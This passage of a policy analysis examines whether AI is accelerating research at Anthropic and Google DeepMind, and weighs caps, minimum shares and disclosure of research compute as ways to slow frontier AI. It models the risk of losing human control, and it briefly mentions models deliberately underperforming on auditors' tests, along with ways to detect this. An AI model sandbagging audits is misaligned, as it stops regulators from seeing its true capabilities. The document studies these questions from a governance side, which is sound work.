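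On that reading, the two estimates concern different scenarios. If AI assistance had never arrived, Anthropic would have had neither the extra labour nor the same reason to buy the extra chips, so 80% could be right. If AI assistance had arrived but research compute had stayed on its old path, Anthropic would have kept only part of the gain. A forecaster studying how better models will affect the pace of research needs the first calculation, while a regulator considering restrictions on research compute needs the second.

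Neither calculation produces a unique percentage, because labour and compute multiply each other. When both double, progress goes from 1 to 2. Without the extra compute it would only reach 1.46, which loses 54% of the gain, and without the extra labour it would only reach 1.37, which loses 63%. These losses add up to 117%. Tadepalli's 55–45 split avoids the double counting by using logarithms, but it doesn't measure what would happen if either input disappeared.

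The difference also matters for Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic requires only that the acceleration be plausibly attributable to AI, and a company shouldn't be able to avoid its own threshold by buying more chips for its agents to use. So the threshold could be met with AI responsible for 44% of the acceleration, though a strict reader could say that compute and other inputs explain most of it.

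### Did research compute grow faster?

Tadepalli's argument is about what Anthropic had an incentive to do. To test it, an assessor needs to know whether research compute actually rose above its old trend, because growth at the old rate can't explain an acceleration.

Public figures allow a rough test. Anthropic's spending on cloud compute grew 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, a period that roughly matches METR's baseline. By You's estimate, the company was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $6.8 billion in 2025, which is growth of about 4.8-fold a year. After one year, Anthropic would have had 4.8 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 1.8 times as much to spend as at the old growth rate. If research kept a constant share and chip prices didn't change, the formula implies that compute alone made software progress 1.8^0.45 ≈ 1.3 times as fast.

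On a logarithmic scale, that would account for roughly 40% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, close to Tadepalli's 36%, though the match may be luck. If research fell from 60% of compute spending to 49%, one of the possible values for the third quarter, the 1.8 would drop to about 1.5 and the speed-up from compute to about 1.2. More expensive short-term chips would reduce it further. The baseline is also questionable, because Anthropic's spending grew almost sixfold between 2023 and 2024, and growth in 2026 was not unusually fast by comparison.

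Anthropic could settle this part of the dispute by publishing its research compute for each quarter since early 2024, with final training runs listed separately. If the total continued its earlier trend, Tadepalli's explanation would be wrong, whatever the right exponents are.

### How tightly compute limits research

The amount of AI help researchers would need to produce the acceleration METR measured also depends on research compute. Cotra notes that a model's capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, for the rate of overall progress to double.

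Researchers need chips to discover those methods, so their labour has to speed up by even more. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and compute matter equally, and assumes that methods improve two to three times as fast, a range that allows for uncertainty. The gain in labour is the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. A tenfold gain means that each researcher can do everything, including thinking, reading and writing, ten times as fast, which is different from having ten times as many colleagues. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

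Extra research compute would greatly reduce the labour gain this calculation requires. With Tadepalli's exponents, improving methods 2.5 to 3 times as fast takes 5.3 to 7.4 times the labour if research compute stays on its old path. If research compute grows by the same factor as labour, the same speedup takes only 2.5 to 3 times the labour. Tadepalli's account therefore implies that AI is helping individual researchers much less than Cotra thinks.

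The staff reports are hard to reconcile with Tadepalli's account. A 12-fold gain in labour with a matching rise in compute should make methods improve 12 times as fast, much faster than anything METR measured. Staff may be overestimating the gain, new ideas may have become much harder to find, or research compute may have grown much less than labour. People have also reached different estimates from more objective data. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, concluded from this that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He notes that others at METR disagree (Kwa 2026).

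Researchers also disagree about what will happen if AI labour keeps growing faster than compute. If a company got ten times the research labour but no more chips, software progress would become 3.5 times as fast under Tadepalli's formula. It would become 4.8 times as fast if labour and compute were easy to substitute for each other (σ = 2), but only 1.7 times as fast if they were hard to substitute (σ = 0.4). In the last case, even unlimited labour would add almost nothing more, because researchers would already be waiting for experiments to finish.

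METR's measurements are some evidence against the most restrictive version of this view, unless research compute also grew. With σ at 0.4 and compute on its old path, no amount of AI labour could have made methods improve 2.5 times as fast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The finding also covers a company that was expanding its compute about fourfold a year, so it is weak evidence about what would happen to a company that could not get more chips.

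The result surprised several people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose formula Tadepalli uses, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Forecasters who were so wrong about the pace of research may also be wrong about how much compute limits it.

### Google DeepMind's contrasting report

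Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

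Claude was also writing a "large majority" of the code merged into production at Anthropic, according to the company's August risk report, as cited in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Two companies can therefore automate most of their coding yet report very different effects on progress. Anthropic may have had better agents or given them more of the work around the code, such as designing experiments and interpreting results. The companies also use different indices, and Google DeepMind assessed itself while METR assessed Anthropic.

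Google DeepMind's explanation for Argon is that increased research compute was a cause of the better model and that AI assistance played no special part. An assessor who saw only the increase in compute might have taken it as a sign of automation.

A few weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression when he told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a significant factor in the company's recent gains (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). AI's contribution may have grown since the October report, or it may have been large for some time but only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A chief executive discussing a company's competitive position also has a reason to stress how advanced its methods are. For the period it covers, the steady index is stronger evidence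 than the interview.

### An invented example of updating

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is automating its research faster than it was a year ago. The company then reports that its staff's agents have doubled their share of inference, with evaluations and reinforcement-learning attempts excluded. The assessor judges that such a rise had a 60% chance of happening if automation had sped up and a 20% chance if it had not, so it is three times likelier under faster automation:

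- Starting odds: 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.43
- New odds: 0.43 × 3 ≈ 1.29
- New probability: 1.29 ÷ 2.29 ≈ 56%

The 20% covers the innocent explanations, such as a fall in customer use, a new definition or agents left running on trivial jobs. If job records ruled out explanations that make up half of that 20%, the likelihood ratio would rise from three to six and the assessor's belief to 72%. The report is weaker evidence if the company publishes such figures only when they rise. If that reduced the ratio to 1.5, the assessor's belief would reach only 39%.

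The company might also report that its staff's spending on agents has doubled. This should barely change the assessor's estimate, because spending and chip time both measure the same use of the same agents. Multiplying the odds by three again would count that use twice and raise the estimate to 79%.

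## Using the allocation as a limit

A company that only publishes the share of its computing power used for research can let that share change as its business changes. Once the company has promised to keep the share below 20%, or a law requires it to, managers start planning around the number. They might cut research, buy more chips so that 20% of the total allows more research, relabel some research computing jobs, or pay another firm to run them. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable when people have a reason to hit a target.

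A limit also makes the figure weaker evidence about the company. A reported 19% shows that the company is staying under a 20% limit, but not how much research it would choose to do without one. Small errors also matter more. An error of six percentage points makes little difference when research takes 66% of compute, but under a 20% limit it could mean that the company is doing 30% more research than the rule allows.

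Lifland therefore wants companies to set up verified disclosure before anyone imposes a limit. Even a rule that isn't about compute, such as a ban on using new models for research, fails if a company can break it on unmonitored chips.

### Minimum shares, caps and triggers

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, offers the US government several ways to slow AI development. One is to set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes, leaving 5% for capabilities research. A 100% minimum for customers would amount to a pause, which the group suggests as a stopgap. The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. For now, it recommends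 a trial minimum of 5% to 20% for safety research.

Dean and Larsen, who published their proposal three months later, would cap capabilities research directly. They illustrate the cap with two versions of the invented ledger described earlier:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic later trained on | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
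| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities total, counting the reused traffic, falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US think tank Institute for Progress, proposes a conditional version. The government would first work out which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely, making models safer, or helping society withstand the effects of new capabilities. The report gives no threshold or target share, and it leaves open whether the government should influence where the resources go. Under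 this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

A conditional rule imposes little burden if the danger never appears. But it may take effect too late, because a company could cross the threshold well before an evaluator notices, especially if AI research is speeding up.

### Gan's model

More compute for safety has to come from either customers or capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks which is the better source, using a model of one AI company, its customers and a regulator. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything.

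The regulator chooses the shares that make a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, as unlikely as possible within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late. The model doesn't include a rival that might overtake the company, so the second limit is used to represent that threat.

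Danger comes partly from each month spent with a model of a given ability and partly from each step to a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger from then on. If H is the danger added up over the whole period, then:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

If the compute comes from serving customers, capabilities arrive on schedule and customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capabilities research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time before each new level of capability, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level. Customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that would become available when capabilities research finished.

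The choice therefore depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use. In the baseline, capabilities research is the better source of extra safety compute if customers would end up with less than 63.5% of all compute after the 18 months, and customers are the better source if they would end up with more. If customers could use everything that capabilities research released, their share would rise to 95%, so the extra safety compute should come from them. If they could use none of it, their share would stay at 45%, and capabilities research should contribute as well.

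Gan then compares several rules, starting from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed:

| Rule | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant share | 14.8% | 58% |
| Customers pay, most safety work early | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

Early safety work does better because it protects against more of the future danger and because the company has fewer chips then, so customers lose less. Letting the regulator also cut capabilities research improves the last result by less than one percentage point.

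If the full-speed probability is 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Early safety work removes about half of the danger in both cases, since H drops from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. Both full-speed probabilities are inputs to the calculation. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the assumed effectiveness of safety research comes from the same group's guess that good regulation could lower the risk to 40%. No one has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of losing control of AI.

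### Which of Gan's results depend on assumptions

The probabilities depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when the 18 months do. In a variant where it continues, a constant-share rule with the same limit on lost services leaves the probability of catastrophe at about 99%. The 63.5% threshold barely moves in that case, or when the full-speed period lasts anywhere from 9 to 36 months. It does move with three other assumptions:

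- **The research share.** If capabilities research starts with more than 64% of compute, it should give up some of its chips however many customers could use. Below 42%, customers should always pay.
- **How much progress depends on compute.** The model assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of research compute, an exponent of 0.5. Below 0.31, research should always contribute, and above 0.85 customers should always pay. The 0.45 in Greenblatt's formula is between these values.
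- **How customers value extra service.** If the value of service rises with its fourth root instead of its square root, the threshold goes from 63.5% to 240%, so research should contribute in every case.

Gan calculates from Anthropic's share-offering documents that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went to research, free users, internal use and everything else. That is more than the earlier rough estimates for the second quarter, which assumed serving margins of 60% to 80%, and it implies a margin of around 87%. Under the model's rule, Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capabilities research if research's share is above 64%. The 73% is a minimum for all these uses together, so it doesn't show whether research alone exceeds that threshold. If the combined figure were exactly 73% and uses other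 than research took 10 points of it, research would have 63%.

A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), tests the AI Futures Project's minimum shares. The shares lengthen the 18 months to 30. In ten versions of the model with different assumptions about safety research, they lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. If safety research achieves nothing, they raise the probability by 5.4 points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model.

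Limits on shares of computing power make the delay predictable but leave the remaining risk uncertain. With a direct limit on monthly risk, the length of the delay depends on how well safety research works. If the research were a quarter as effective as assumed in the model, staying under the paper's risk limit would take 52 months of delay, more than four times the 12 the regulator allows.

### Growth in total compute

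A cap on a share doesn't stop research compute from growing. Suppose a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, and its total compute grows fourfold a year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending. Capabilities research gets back to its original amount of compute after t years, where:

20% × 4^t = 66%

t = ln(66 ÷ 20) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.86 years, or about ten months

The table gives the number of months for other caps and growth rates, always starting from 66%.

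| Capabilities share after the cut | Total doubles each year | Total triples | Total quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21 | 13 | 10 |
| 15% | 26 | 16 | 13 |
| 5% | 45 | 28 | 22 |

After ten months under the 20% cap, the company has as much research compute as it had before the cap. Without the cap, it would have 3.3 times as much. The cap therefore keeps research compute ten months behind its old path for as long as the cap and the growth rate last.

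AI progress could fall behind by more or less than that. Under Greenblatt's formula, cutting research compute to 20/66 of its uncapped level slows software progress to about 58% of its uncapped speed if research labour stays the same. But the cap also covers the compute that runs research agents. If agents did all the research and their labour fell in proportion, progress would slow to 30% of its uncapped speed. In Gan's model, a smaller cut has a milder effect. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the 18 months by 4.1 months, or 7.5 months if total compute were not growing.

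Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. The growth calculation would be a serious objection to presenting a fixed 20% cap as a permanent solution, but it doesn't refute their proposal, which is meant only as a temporary delay.

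A regulator could cap the amount of research compute instead of the share. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a rising tax on research compute below the cap, and a separate cap on individual training runs as a backstop. If the company in the example had to keep its research compute at the reduced amount while its total compute quadrupled every year, research would take 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two. The regulator would have to choose a single unit to measure compute across all types of chip, and decide whether a company with a tenth of the leader's compute should get the same allowance.

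Gan also points out that limiting research's share of compute can encourage a company to buy more chips. Under a 20% cap, a company that wants to return to its original 66 units of research compute needs 330 units in total. It could afford that many only if customers paid for most of the other 264.

### Better algorithms

More efficient algorithms weaken any limit on compute, whether it applies to a share or an amount. Suppose researchers learn to get twice as much out of each chip every year. Effective research compute then grows eightfold a year when combined with fourfold growth in chips, and the company makes up for the cut to 20% in seven months instead of ten.

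The cap would also slow some of these improvements, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that how tightly compute limits frontier research "is not publicly established". This uncertainty matters more for a cap than for a forecast, because a regulator who overestimates how much research depends on compute will set the limit too loosely.

The AI Futures Project proposes measuring what models can do and adjusting the shares accordingly. Auditors would test internal models, using some private tests that companies can't train for. Companies might respond by making their models underperform deliberately. The group thinks auditors could detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and by checking the research records for signs that it was trained to underperform. But a model can't be tested until it exists, so even with accurate scores, the regulator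 would always be adjusting to progress that had already happened.

The group also criticises its own proposal because a constant share adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. Extra time would be more valuable with highly capable models, because the risks are greater and the models could help with safety research. For this reason, the group considers a well-run limit on assessed risk better in principle, although companies could pressure the assessors and a government could more easily misuse their judgements to punish a company it disliked.

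Another option is to let companies use only certain models for research, such as those that finished training at least nine months ago. This slows progress less at first and more once models are highly capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), two forum users who support caps, consider caps about as good as such delays or slightly better. Political feasibility aside, they would combine the two, because the cap takes effect immediately and the delay keeps working for longer.

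### Relabelling and work done elsewhere

If capabilities work is capped at 20% of compute, a company that labels one percentage point of it as something else can do 5% more. The temptation grows as the cap tightens, because under a 5% cap the same relabelling allows 20% more. Westover and Sheffield address this by counting doubtful work as capabilities, so that most attempts at relabelling fail.

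A minimum share of compute for safety research needs a different safeguard, because companies will want to count as much work as possible towards it. The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors check whether the company has published the work, which is easier than judging whether it was safety research. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for all of the work and share the results with its competitors. The group would start the minimum at 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used it all for capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the system worked.

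If companies must publish their safety experiments, they may run them on older or simpler systems to avoid revealing their best algorithms, which would make the results less useful. The group would let companies withhold some code with an auditor's approval, but would not let them withhold any advance in capabilities. A company could also meet the minimum with experiments that use a lot of compute but teach researchers very little. Publication would expose this but not prevent it. Companies could instead donate the compute to outside safety organisations, which would have more reason to use it well.

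Minimums for customers can also fail if an outside firm rents a company's models, uses them to generate and grade training data, and sells the data back. The company would record the work as serving a customer even though it was part of training the next model. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies under the rule from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. It thinks harsh penalties and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce this, but would prefer auditors with extensive access inside each company.

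Those bans still don't cover independent firms that use rented models to build a frontier model. If 70% of the industry's compute has to serve customers, some of those customers may be new AI developers. A rule would have to cover any firm whose research compute exceeded a certain amount, including compute it uses indirectly by paying for answers from another company's model.

### The cost to companies

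In Dean and Larsen's example, the compute that serves customers rises from 21% of the total to 52%, including the traffic that the company trains on, so the company could serve two and a half times as many requests with the same chips. According to Anthropic's share-offering documents, as quoted by Gan, demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, so at least some of the extra capacity should sell. Proponents use these potential sales as their main answer to the charge that a cap would ruin AI companies. This answer is more persuasive for a cap than for an outright pause in which chips sit idle.

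The extra revenue may still be disappointing, because prices would fall if every leading company moved its chips to serving customers at once. Some training clusters are also poorly suited to serving customers, and Anthropic warns investors in its filing that it could be left with leased infrastructure that doesn't fit its needs. Gan infers from the same filing that Anthropic already values research compute above the revenue it could earn from customers, since it keeps chips in research while it has more demand than it can serve. Under a cap, such a company would lose part of its lead over competitors as well as sales of future models.

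A company that adopts a cap alone bears this burden while its competitors do not. A legal limit that applies to everyone avoids much of this problem. Fist and colleagues similarly ask that any policy not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

### Rivals outside the rule

A US limit wouldn't bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers learn much from the outputs and algorithms of American models, so they would slow down too. If Chinese companies came close to catching up, the US government could lift the limit. The group adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a determined state, so racing ahead might give China more to steal.

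Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. How much of that advantage survives depends on the cap. Suppose companies in both countries now use 66% of their compute for capabilities research:

- With a US cap of 20%, the American advantage in research compute falls from 9 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1.
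- If the US share falls to 5%, as under the AI Futures Project's example minimums, China has about one and a half times as much research compute as the United States.

Parrack's argument therefore supports a moderate cap better than a severe one. The calculation treats each country's compute as a single pool, but China might be able to combine its companies' chips when the United States couldn't. Parrack also considers this objection.

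An international agreement would remove the need to stay ahead, but it would also have to deal with growing compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes work can reach the old frontier, and the less time the other has to respond. In one example, the countries can sustain the agreement for about 19 months.

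### What the law requires now

No law in California, New York or the European Union appears to require an AI company to report how it divides its compute. Their rules deal with the training compute of individual models and, to some extent, with internal use:

| Rule | Compute | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Large developers send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk |
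| New York's RAISE Act | Also uses training compute to decide which models it covers | Large developers describe how they assess and manage the risk |
| EU code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily | Signatories document the compute used to train a model | For the riskiest models, signatories describe any use in developing other models |

A company could comply with all three without revealing whether research took 20% or 80% of its chips. Thresholds based on a single training run also don't count most research compute, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not exceed California's threshold.

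Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by disclosing their compute figures in the risk framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. False figures there could expose a company to the law's penalties for misleading statements. Those penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The cap is one reason to move the figures into financial disclosures, as Dean and Larsen want.

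Fist and colleagues recommend that Congress require incident reports, whistleblower protections, and transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated AI research. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the pending frontier AI bills. Six AI and chip companies have committed to monitor their models and have independent auditors assess their controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September. According to Gan, the accord does not specify how much compute should go to safety research.

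A duty to report would also require new record-keeping. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as one pool that it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6% figure for safety relied on best-effort labels for a single week. The company would need to label its jobs routinely before it could show that it complied with a cap.
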